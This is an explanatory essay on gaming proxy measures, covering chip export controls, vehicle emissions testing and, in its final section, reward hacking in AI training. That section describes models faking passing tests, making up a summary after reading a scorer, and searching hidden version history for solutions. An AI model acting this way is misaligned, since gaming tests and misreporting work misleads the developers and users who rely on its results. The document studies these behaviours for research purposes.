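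The H20 was the sort of chip Raimondo had described, and the government restricted its export 16 months later, under a new administration. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company would need a licence to export to China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The government did this by letter, which is quicker than writing a new public rule. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments.

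Shortly before, IFP had called for such a letter under an existing rule. Since 2022 the government had restricted exports of chips for Chinese supercomputers, which it defined by a machine's total performance. Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s. IFP calculated that to stay under the limit, they would have had to spread the chips across roughly 500 data centres, with fewer than 2,700 in each. Companies get more out of AI chips by concentrating them, so IFP thought they were very unlikely to spread them out.

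If IFP was right, the H20 passed the test for individual chips but its expected use failed the test for supercomputers, so part of the gap was a failure of enforcement. A limit on use is harder to design around than a limit on a chip, but enforcing it requires finding out what the buyer is doing.

### Letting more powerful chips through

In July 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20 after all. Officials later said that they expected 15 per cent of the revenue. The chip was no less capable than it had been in April, so the reversal was a political decision. It does not count as another turn of Kane's cycle, because the government was not responding to avoidance.

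The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect in January. It replaced the normal refusal of licences for China with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

The H200 has the same TPP as the banned H800 and more than six times that of the H20. Its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second, compared with the H20's 4,000. So the government was prepared to consider a chip that exceeded the H20 on both measures, nine months after it had blocked the H20.

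The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than half of one per cent below the new limit. AMD launched it more than a year before the limit was set, and officials appear to have chosen the limit to fit the chip. A product just below a threshold is evidence that the firm responded to it only if the threshold came first.

Even so, the government had learnt something from the earlier rounds. The January rule set a limit on memory bandwidth, and several of its conditions make it hard to use a chip designed specially for China:

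- The chip must already have been on sale in the US when the government published the rule.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau cannot exceed 50 per cent of the number shipped to customers in the US.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves, and the laboratory chooses the sample.
- The exporter must explain any changes to the model's specifications since its launch.

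The second condition alone would have excluded the A800 and the H20 if Nvidia had sold them only in China, because their sales limit would have been zero. These conditions apply only to the new route, so a company could still try to design a chip below the 2023 limits.

By this point, the rule was meant to serve commercial aims as well as keep capable chips out of China. Exporters must show that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs at the same time on chips that met the same performance thresholds. Since the tests must take place in the US, a chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese customer would first pass through American customs.

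Loosening a rule can also create a gap by accident. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the announcement left unclear whether an older requirement still covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The government confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did.

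### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent one in another country. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing capacity to large Chinese technology companies. The customers sent their data and programs over the internet, and the chips never entered China.

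Using this gap required no redesign, and the gap was older than the chip limits. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces it to a January 2009 opinion in which the Bureau concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules. The Bureau confirmed that view in 2014. The 2022 rule restricted where chips could go in order to limit what Chinese organisations could do with them, but cloud computing already let organisations use chips without receiving them.

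The government closed the gap in November 2026, just over four years after the first chip rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The same applies to the other countries under a US arms embargo, and to Macau.

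"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which cites section 744.24 of the regulations. That is about 760 H200s. The threshold is another notch, and operators could try to stay under it by dividing the work among several data centres. The rule addresses this by adding together "linked data centres", which are sites networked to work as one. California similarly counts affiliated companies together.

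On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster suggested that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. Separating it may be ordinary compliance, since an operator needs to know how much it supplies to whom. It could also be a first step towards keeping each site's total below 12,000,000.

Two other features may cause problems. The total counts only processing performance, so a customer that mainly wants to run models could rent chips with more memory bandwidth for the same TPP. The licence requirement also does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. The same chips can train a language model, so a data centre has to know what its customers are doing with them.

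The rule also addresses rerouting through other countries. It requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting other senior officials, which should be faster than writing a new rule.

### Why the government was slower

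As Kane predicted, Nvidia moved faster than the government in both rounds of redesign. News of a redesigned chip appeared about a month after the 2022 rule and 23 days after the 2023 rule. The government took a year to stop sales of the A800 and H800, and nearly 18 months from the second rule to restrict the H20. These intervals are rough because Nvidia had advance warning in the first round and the redesign dates come from press reports rather than deliveries.

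Legal procedure explains little of the delay. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before they adopt it, but export controls are exempt. The November 2026 rule took effect three days after its release, with comments to follow. Raimondo was exaggerating when she promised to act the next day, but the law did not prevent her from acting that fast.

Limited resources and expertise were among the problems. Raimondo complained in the same speech that the Bureau had a budget of $200 million, about the cost of "a few fighter jets". IFP argued that AI researchers had recognised the importance of inference chips almost a year before its paper, and it wanted a technical team in government that could warn officials earlier. But information about the H20 was available, since Patel and colleagues had reported its speed at inference before it went into mass production.

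Officials also disagreed about what to do. The Bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rental rule and directed its release. TechSpot reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of blocking action for months. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called the arrangement unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted to the end. John Moolenaar, who chairs the congressional Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule and said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years".

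Delay matters more when buyers know a rule is coming. Plans to control high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before the government acted in December 2024. IFP reports that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, used the time to stockpile a year's supply. Huawei also obtained more than two million advanced chip components through shell companies, in violation of the controls. Using shell companies was deception rather than threshold gaming, so a better-chosen threshold would not have stopped it.

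The controls still had some effect. DeepSeek's chief executive complained that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. The H800 and H20 were worse for many purposes than the chips Nvidia sold elsewhere. IFP thinks Chinese companies would probably have developed powerful models much more quickly with full access to the best chips.

But most of the patches applied only to future sales. By spring 2025, China had roughly a million H20s, and the new licence requirement did not remove them. The rental rule goes further because it applies to changes in how someone uses a chip after export. Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

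## Vehicle emissions: designing for the test

Anyone can calculate a chip's processing score from its published specifications, but a car's emissions depend on its speed, its load and the weather. Regulators who want to limit emissions must therefore specify a test and use the result as a proxy for pollution on the road. Like Nvidia, carmakers can design around the limit, but they can also design around the test conditions.

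### How a laboratory test works

Technicians test a car's emissions with its driven wheels on rollers. A driver follows a line on a screen that shows the required speed at every second, and the rollers resist the wheels to imitate air drag and friction. The technicians collect the exhaust and calculate how many grams of each gas the car emitted per kilometre.

Regulators publish the test's sequence of speeds, known as the driving cycle, so that every manufacturer faces the same test and engineers can check a design before submitting it. Until 2017, new models in the European Union were tested on the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). It lasted just under 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres at an average of 34 kilometres an hour, with gentler acceleration than in most people's driving.

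Manufacturers may lawfully tune a car to a test cycle. The car stood still for almost a quarter of the New European Driving Cycle, so a system that switches off the engine at a standstill saved more fuel in the laboratory than it would for someone who mostly drives on motorways. The system is still useful in city traffic, but the test exaggerated its benefit.

Manufacturers could also use the test's tolerances to lower a car's official result without changing its emissions on the road. The laboratory could be between 20 and 30 degrees Celsius, and a warm engine burns less fuel. The driver could stray from the required speed by up to 2 kilometres an hour. Regulators accepted the carbon dioxide (CO2) figure a manufacturer declared as long as the measured figure was no more than 4 per cent higher. Manufacturers supplied the setting for the rollers' resistance, which they obtained by letting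 a car coast on a track, and a carefully prepared car on a smooth track gave a lower setting. Because these advantages multiply, four of them worth 3 per cent each would reduce the result by about 11 per cent (0.97⁴ = 0.885).

A car's software can also detect a fixed test and change how the engine runs during it. It can recognize the test because the wheels turn on rollers while the steering wheel stays still, and the speed follows a pattern that engineers know to the second. American and European law both prohibit "defeat devices", broadly meaning controls that make the emissions system less effective in normal driving. Both allow exceptions, for example to protect the engine from damage.

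### The Volkswagen case

Diesel engines produce large amounts of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Removing them takes extra fuel or a urea solution that needs refilling, and heavy use wears out some of the emission-control equipment. A manufacturer that runs this equipment less can offer a cheaper or more convenient car.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), published measurements from three diesel cars driven on American roads with gas analysers attached to the exhaust. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so a diesel car could evidently meet it. Both Volkswagens passed when California's regulator tested them on rollers.

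Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested them and found their road emissions were still too high. The company admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models without an explanation. The cars had a second set of engine settings intended to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

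The software identified the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the government's notice of violation: "These inputs precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". The emissions controls ran in full when the inputs matched and at reduced strength at all other times. The lookup-table compiler also depended on recognising its tests.

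Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the US, from model years 2009 to 2016. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, those with 2-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and those with 3-litre engines up to nine times. In 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. The charges covered both the software and lying to investigators. Volkswagen had installed the software in 11 million vehicles worldwide. Its fines and compensation had reached more than €32 billion by July 2026, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's Norwegian report *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

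A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices. It told manufacturers that it might test cars under driving conditions outside the standard cycles, and officials declined to reveal what the extra tests would be.

### Repeat cases

Volkswagen had already paid $120,000 in 1974 to settle a complaint about temperature switches that turned off emissions controls in some of its 1973 cars.

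In October 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, settled with the US government over about 1.3 million engines. The official test mostly involved changing speeds and loads. On long stretches of steady motorway driving, the engines' software altered the timing of fuel injection, which saved fuel but raised nitrogen oxide emissions to up to three times the limit. The companies paid $83.4 million in civil penalties, and the full cost of the settlements, including work on cleaner engines, exceeded $1 billion. The settlements also required on-road testing, and a research centre at West Virginia University that developed portable equipment for it later exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating.

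Cummins faced another emissions case in 2024. The government alleged that the company had fitted defeat devices to about 630,000 engines for Ram pickup trucks from model years 2013 to 2019, and had failed to disclose emissions software in another 330,000 from later years. Cummins agreed to a civil penalty of $1.675 billion, the largest ever under the Clean Air Act, without admitting wrongdoing.

| US settlement | Vehicles or engines | Penalties | Penalty for each |
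|---|---|---|---|
| Seven diesel-engine makers, 1998 | 1,300,000 | $83.4 million | $64 |
| Volkswagen, 2017 | 590,000 | $4.3 billion | $7,300 |
| Cummins, 2024 | 960,000 | $1.675 billion | $1,700 |

These figures leave out recalls, buybacks and spending on cleaner engines, which cost some companies much more than the penalties. Even so, $64 was small compared with the value of the fuel that a long-distance truck could save. The Cummins case is good evidence that the 1998 settlement did not deter one of the companies that signed it. It is weaker evidence about larger penalties, because the first trucks went on sale before the Volkswagen scandal. The table also omits manufacturers who considered cheating and decided against it.

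### Where tuning ends and a defeat device begins

Many other diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory, and about 1.6 million claimants sued manufacturers in England. The High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) reports the result of the first trial, which examined sample vehicles built between 2012 and 2017. Both sides agreed that the cars had to meet the numerical limits only in the approval test, so high emissions on the road could not settle the case by themselves.

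The judge, Sara Cockerill, ruled that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test, and its purpose must be to make the emissions controls work better when it detects that feature. Showing that a control became less effective on the road was not enough. This definition protects a manufacturer whose system happens to work best in test conditions, but it requires claimants to prove why engineers chose a setting.

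Three of the 20 sample vehicles contained prohibited devices, according to Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants. One was a Mercedes with software that controlled engine coolant temperature. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that the judge found this device did not make the emissions system less effective. A device could therefore break the rule because of its purpose, even if it made no proven difference to pollution.

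The claimants' lawyers plan to appeal, complaining that courts elsewhere in Europe interpret the law much more broadly. The High Court accepted that under an alternative reading of the law, it would have found defeat devices in cars from all the lead manufacturers. So whether the same engineering counts as lawful tuning or a defeat device can depend on the country.

### A new laboratory cycle

Carbon dioxide emissions are easier to track over time than those of nitrogen oxides, because they are proportional to the fuel a car burns and many drivers record how much they buy. The EU adopted CO2 standards for new cars in 2009, using each manufacturer's sales-weighted average as the proxy. In the ICCT report *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) found that emissions on the road exceeded the official figures by 4 per cent for cars registered in 2001 and by about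 37 per cent for those registered in 2016. Between 2009 and 2020, official emissions fell by 26 per cent, but emissions on the road fell by only 12 per cent.

Some gap is expected because drivers use air conditioning and carry luggage, and a regulator could allow for a constant gap when setting the limit. But these habits can hardly have changed enough in 15 years to explain a ninefold increase. Tuning cars for the test and exploiting its tolerances are a better explanation, although their effects are hard to separate in the data from those of technologies that simply suited the old test cycle.

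The EU began to replace the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) in September 2017. The WLTP cycle lasts 30 minutes and covers 23 kilometres, with higher speeds and less time at a standstill, and the procedure has tighter tolerances. Using fuel records from the German website Spritmonitor.de, Díaz and colleagues found that the average gap between official and real-world fuel consumption for cars registered in 2018 was 30 per cent with NEDC figures and about 8 per cent with WLTP figures. The cars did not have to improve for the gap to shrink, because the new test measured their fuel consumption more accurately.

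The gap then grew again, reaching 11 to 12 per cent in the Spritmonitor data by 2021–2023, though it appeared to stabilise in 2024. Excluding battery-electric cars, official average emissions fell by 16 per cent between 2018 and 2023, while emissions on the road fell by 1 per cent.

### Inflated baselines

The change of test gave manufacturers a temporary reason to overstate emissions. The EU planned to set its 2025 and 2030 targets as percentage cuts from a baseline measured under the new procedure, so a higher baseline would make the targets easier to meet.

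Suppose a manufacturer's cars emit 120 grams per kilometre and it must cut that by 15 per cent, to 102. If it overstates the baseline by 4.5 per cent, to 125.4, the target becomes 106.6, which is 4.6 grams easier to meet without any change to the cars.

In July 2018 the European Commission reported that manufacturers were declaring values on average 4.5 per cent above their own measurements, and in some cases 13 per cent above. It also found signs that some had run tests with a depleted battery, which makes the engine work harder, or with the stop-start system switched off. The EU responded by basing the targets on measured values and tightening the test instructions.

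The Commission caught this early because both the declared and measured values were on record. In the terms used for the polluting factory, the manufacturers had both distorted a measurement and gained influence over the rule itself, because their reports would help set the next limit.

### Tests on the road

The EU also began to test cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides and fine particles on public roads, and set requirements for new models from September 2017. Each car carries portable analysers on a drive of 90 to 120 minutes through towns, countryside and motorways. Because traffic and weather vary, software cannot recognise the test by matching the trip to a fixed pattern of speeds.

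Diesel cars approved under these rules emit far less nitrogen oxide on the road than the previous generation did. However, the rules let cars emit more on the road than the laboratory limit, at first 2.1 times as much and later 1.43 times, because portable equipment is less accurate than laboratory equipment.

Regulators discard on-road test trips in extreme temperatures, at high altitude or with very aggressive driving, so a manufacturer has less reason to control emissions in those conditions. This leaves a smaller gap than laboratory testing did, because most people do little of their driving in those conditions. The on-road test also sets no limit for CO2, and regulators still use laboratory results to decide whether a manufacturer meets its CO2 target.

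### Fuel meters and plug-in hybrids

Since 2021, new cars in the EU with combustion engines have had to carry a meter that records the fuel they use and the distance they travel. Garages read the meter during servicing, or the car sends the data to its manufacturer. Díaz and colleagues analysed readings from about 8 million cars registered between 2021 and 2023. Cars other than plug-in hybrids emitted 18 per cent more CO2 than their official figures in 2021 and 19 per cent more in 2023.

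These figures are higher than the Spritmonitor ones for the same years, probably because the website's users mostly drive their own cars. Earlier ICCT work found a larger gap for company cars. The 8 per cent for 2018 and the 19 per cent for 2023 are therefore not comparable, and do not show that the gap more than doubled. The gap measured by the meters also varied widely between makes, from 9 per cent for Toyota to 26 per cent for Renault and Fiat, which is hard to attribute to drivers alone.

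The meters revealed a much larger problem with plug-in hybrids, which run on a rechargeable battery until it is empty and then mainly on petrol or diesel. The official figure depends on an assumed share of electric driving called the utility factor:

official CO2 = utility factor × CO2 in battery mode + (1 − utility factor) × CO2 in engine mode

Regulators take the utility factor from a curve that rises with the car's electric range. Range is therefore a proxy for how often the driver will plug the car in. Many drivers of company cars have little reason to plug in, particularly if their employer pays for fuel.

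An analysis by the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) found that official ratings were based on about 84 per cent electric driving, whereas the meters showed about 27 per cent, according to a summary by Particle News. If a car emits nothing in battery mode, an official figure of 28 grams per kilometre and an electric share of 84 per cent imply 175 grams per kilometre in engine mode. With an electric share of 27 per cent, the same car would emit 128 grams per kilometre on average.

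That is close to what happened. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 had an average official figure of 28 grams but emitted 138 on the road, according to T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, published in September 2026. For those registered in 2024, the official figure fell to 24 grams while the road figure rose to 145. Conventional cars emitted 169. T&E campaigns for faster electrification, but Díaz and colleagues report a similar trend using a different averaging method, with road emissions 265 per cent above the official figure in 2021 and 401 per cent above it in 2023.

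A low official emissions figure is worth a lot to a manufacturer. In the pseudonymous analysis *Good on Paper*, LeRaffl (2026) explains that a manufacturer that misses its fleet target pays €95 per gram over the target for every new car it registers. Plug-in hybrids make up 9.8 per cent of EU sales. For a manufacturer with that share, counting them at 145 grams instead of 24 would raise the fleet average by about 12 grams. If the manufacturer were already at its limit, the penalty would be about €1,100 for each car it sold, hybrid or not.

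The EU had already scheduled lower utility factors to correct this, with one update due on 29 November 2026. The day before, the Commission proposed freezing the factor until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). The Commission argued that the freeze would give manufacturers time to invest and encourage longer ranges. The member states or the European Parliament can still object, and LeRaffl reports that a committee will vote on 8 December.

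The Commission's argument has some merit, since a longer range does let a willing owner drive further on electricity. But the official and road figures moved in opposite directions between 2023 and 2024, so the proxy rewards something other than lower emissions. The regulator had good measurements and a remedy ready but chose to wait. It had reasons to, as German carmakers were under pressure from Chinese competitors and the German carmakers' trade association welcomed the delay.

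Manufacturers may also start gaming the meters. At present they gain little from false readings, because the CO2 standards rely on laboratory results. The Commission is due to assess whether to use meter data to adjust manufacturers' results from 2030 onwards. ICCT's *Coming back to reality* (2022) stresses that such a system would depend on accurate meters. Manufacturers build the meters and have so far collected all the published data, so a regulator that based fines on the readings would need a way to check them.

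### Who gains and who loses

*Who benefits when firms game corrective policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) documents a sharp rise in manufacturers' gaming of European CO2 ratings and simulates its effects with an economic model of the car market. Over a wide range of assumptions, car buyers gained on balance, even when the false ratings fooled them and they paid for more fuel than they expected.

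Buyers can gain from gaming because real improvements cost money. Suppose a strict standard requires technology that adds €1,000 to the price of a car and saves its owner €700 in fuel. If the manufacturer can fake the improvement for €100 and competition forces it to pass on the saving, the buyer pays €900 less for the car and €700 more for fuel, and so is €200 better off. Some people will also choose the wrong car because they believe the rating, but Reynaert and Sallee estimate that this loss is often about a tenth as large as the effect on prices.

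The extra emissions harm the people the standard was meant to protect. Governments that base car taxes or subsidies on official ratings also lose money. The result for buyers holds only if the standard is strict enough to require improvements they would not have paid for themselves, and if manufacturers pass on most of what they save. Buyers have even less reason to object to extra nitrogen oxides, because this pollution does not raise their fuel bills.

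Honest manufacturers are at a disadvantage too. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Reynaert and Sallee report that the policy roughly triples what a single firm gains from gaming when all its competitors are honest. A false rating helps to attract buyers with or without a standard, but under a standard it also saves the firm the cost of compliance, so the firm can undercut competitors who pay for real improvements. A stricter limit widens that advantage unless the regulator also improves the test.

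## How trained AI systems game their specifications

Volkswagen's engineers knew what the emissions test was for when they wrote software to get round it. An AI model can learn an equally effective exploit without anyone planning it, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour happens to score well.

### How an exploit spreads in training

Suppose developers train a model to repair software, and each repair earns a point if it passes a set of tests. The model chooses its words partly at random, so its attempts differ. One attempt passes because it makes the program stop early and report success. Training reinforces this trick as it would a genuine repair, so more attempts in the next batch use it. The model uses the same parameters for every task, so the trick can also spread to tasks outside the training set.

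An exploit can quickly come to dominate a model's attempts during training. Suppose one attempt in 100 uses a trick that always passes, and the other 99 are honest and pass one time in five. Suppose also that each round of training scales each approach's share of the attempts in proportion to its average reward. The trick's average reward is five times that of honest attempts, so the odds of the model using it rise fivefold each round.

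| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the trick | Attempts that pass | Genuine repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 1 | 5% | 24% | 19% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 16% |
| 3 | 56% | 65% | 9% |
| 4 | 86% | 89% | 3% |

A developer who looked only at the pass rate would think the training had gone very well. The result depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. If honest attempts passed 90 per cent of the time, the trick would account for only 1.5 per cent of attempts after four rounds. A trick that never appears in an attempt cannot spread, which gives developers some protection while a model is too weak to find it.

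This calculation does not require the model to want a high score or to know that the trick is cheating. Some early exploits came from systems that could not have known this. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit to generate a regular signal. The search instead produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues published an extensive list of cases of AI systems gaming their specifications in 2020. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes two of the best known. An agent in a boat-racing game went in circles collecting bonus items and never followed the course. A robot meant to grasp an object placed itself between the object and the camera, and the model scoring it wrongly gave it credit. Published lists probably understate how often this happens,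 since 16 of the 26 cases in *AI Finds A Way* were researchers' accounts that had not been published before.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues also gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and its return, J, is the total reward it earns on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

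J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

A change of policy can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy reward may leave some rooms out.

| Rooms the robot cleans | True return | Proxy that counts only the attic | Proxy that counts the attic and bedroom |
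|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic raises its proxy return from 0 to 1 while its true return falls from 2 to 1. The same switch leaves the other proxy's return at 1, and the definition doesn't count a tie as hacking. That proxy ignores the kitchen, but it can't be hacked by any fixed choice of rooms.

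The proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic as well. On average, its true return is 1.5 and its proxy return is 0.5. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, the proxy return rises to 1 and the true return falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy reward is unhackable only when it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Language models choose their words partly at random, so developers are very unlikely to write an unhackable reward for them by leaving a few details out of the true one.

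But the definition requires only that a harmful change of policy exist, even if training never finds it or the harm is trivial. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore calls the condition too restrictive. Its alternative, formalised in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), starts from a reference policy, such as the model's behaviour before training. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, which rules out rewards nobody would sensibly choose. Hacking is then possible if the policy that does best on the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. The software-repair example meets both definitions, because genuine repairs fell from 20 per cent of attempts to 3 per cent.

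### Over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when further gains on a proxy start to do harm. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and called its score the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models on its judgements to serve as proxies. As they optimised language models against a proxy, the gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

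The simplest method they used was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the chosen answers differ, as a distribution, from what the original model would write. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold reward followed

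R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

α reflects how much the early optimisation helps, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. The gain falls back to zero at d = 4, or about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

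Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Picking the highest-scoring answer tends to favor answers that the proxy overrates by chance, so the true gain is smaller than the gain in score. But if the errors are independent and normally distributed, a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors did not meet these conditions or some other failure was involved.

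Larger proxies and more training data improved the results. Surprisingly, a language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. This counts against the idea that stronger models always exploit a proxy more, although two model sizes are not much evidence.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that newer methods, which train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model, show the same pattern and fit the reinforcement-learning formula. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also accounted for the amount of preference data. If a developer has M comparisons between answers and allows a divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). More optimisation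 helps only up to a limit that depends on the data, beyond which it risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

The logarithm makes this limit hard to raise. When data limits the gain, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about 1,000⁴, or a trillion. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their experiments, though they too used a large reward model in place of people.

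These smooth curves describe learned reward models. A flaw in a set of tests can produce a more sudden change, as with the lookup-table compiler. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the true reward collapsed abruptly while the proxy kept rising. In one, Alexander Pan and colleagues built deliberately imperfect proxy rewards for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

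### How often models do it

For *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Kei Nishimura-Gasparian, Robert McCarthy and David Lindner built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its user did not want.

| Setting | What counted as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Giving friendly customers the link for rating the service more often than hostile ones |
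| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description was missing |
| Email assistant | Telling the user to ignore an email about a better email assistant, more often than one about a different kind of assistant |
| Sales | Logging invalid sales to reach a quota |
| Easy coding problems | Passing every test, including one with a wrong expected answer |
| Hard coding problems | The same, with harder problems |
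| Multiple choice with a known score | Picking a wrong answer after learning that it would score highly |
| Multiple choice between actions | Picking an undesirable action because it would bring a high reward |

Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the file for an article it had to summarise was empty. It then read the scoring program, which checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary in the right format.

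They also compared four pairs of models to look for the effect of reinforcement learning. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further in step-by-step reasoning, mainly on mathematics and coding problems that a program could check. The second model gamed its specifications more often in every pair, by between 32 and 170 per cent in relative terms, so a model that had gamed 10 per cent of its tasks would now game between 13 and 27 per cent. The smallest increase came from a pair whose first model had already learned from the answers of other reasoning models.

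The rate rose by an average of 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, which is consistent with exploits spreading most easily to tasks like those in training. Greater ability may explain some of the increase, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a complicated task to have a chance to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase came from training reinforcing particular exploits and how much from a general change in how the models reasoned.

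More reasoning at the time of use made a smaller difference. All six models that could be compared gamed more often on a high reasoning setting than on a low one, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Telling models not to use the specific exploit reduced the rate of gaming for all except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The instruction almost eliminated invalid sales but had much less effect on coding. The developers who most need such an instruction are those who can't name every exploit in advance, so most users would probably get worse results than these.

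The percentages do not measure how often models cheat in ordinary work, because every setting offered an easy opportunity to cheat. The models are also several generations old. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) says that methods for measuring reward hacking are underdeveloped and that many rely on another AI model to judge an agent's reasoning afterwards.

### Searching for the answer

Newer models behave similarly when they work on software. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Each task had a known solution in a later version of the project. Gui removed the later versions, cut off internet access and recorded what the models did.

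Nearly every model tried to find the solution anyway. A model typically made an honest attempt first. When that stalled, it searched the project's version history for a later fix, then looked for deleted data, and sometimes searched the rest of the disk. Gui did not count routine checks of the version history, since a human engineer might make them too. The models rarely searched for solutions to easy problems. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a trick spreads faster when honest work is seldom rewarded.

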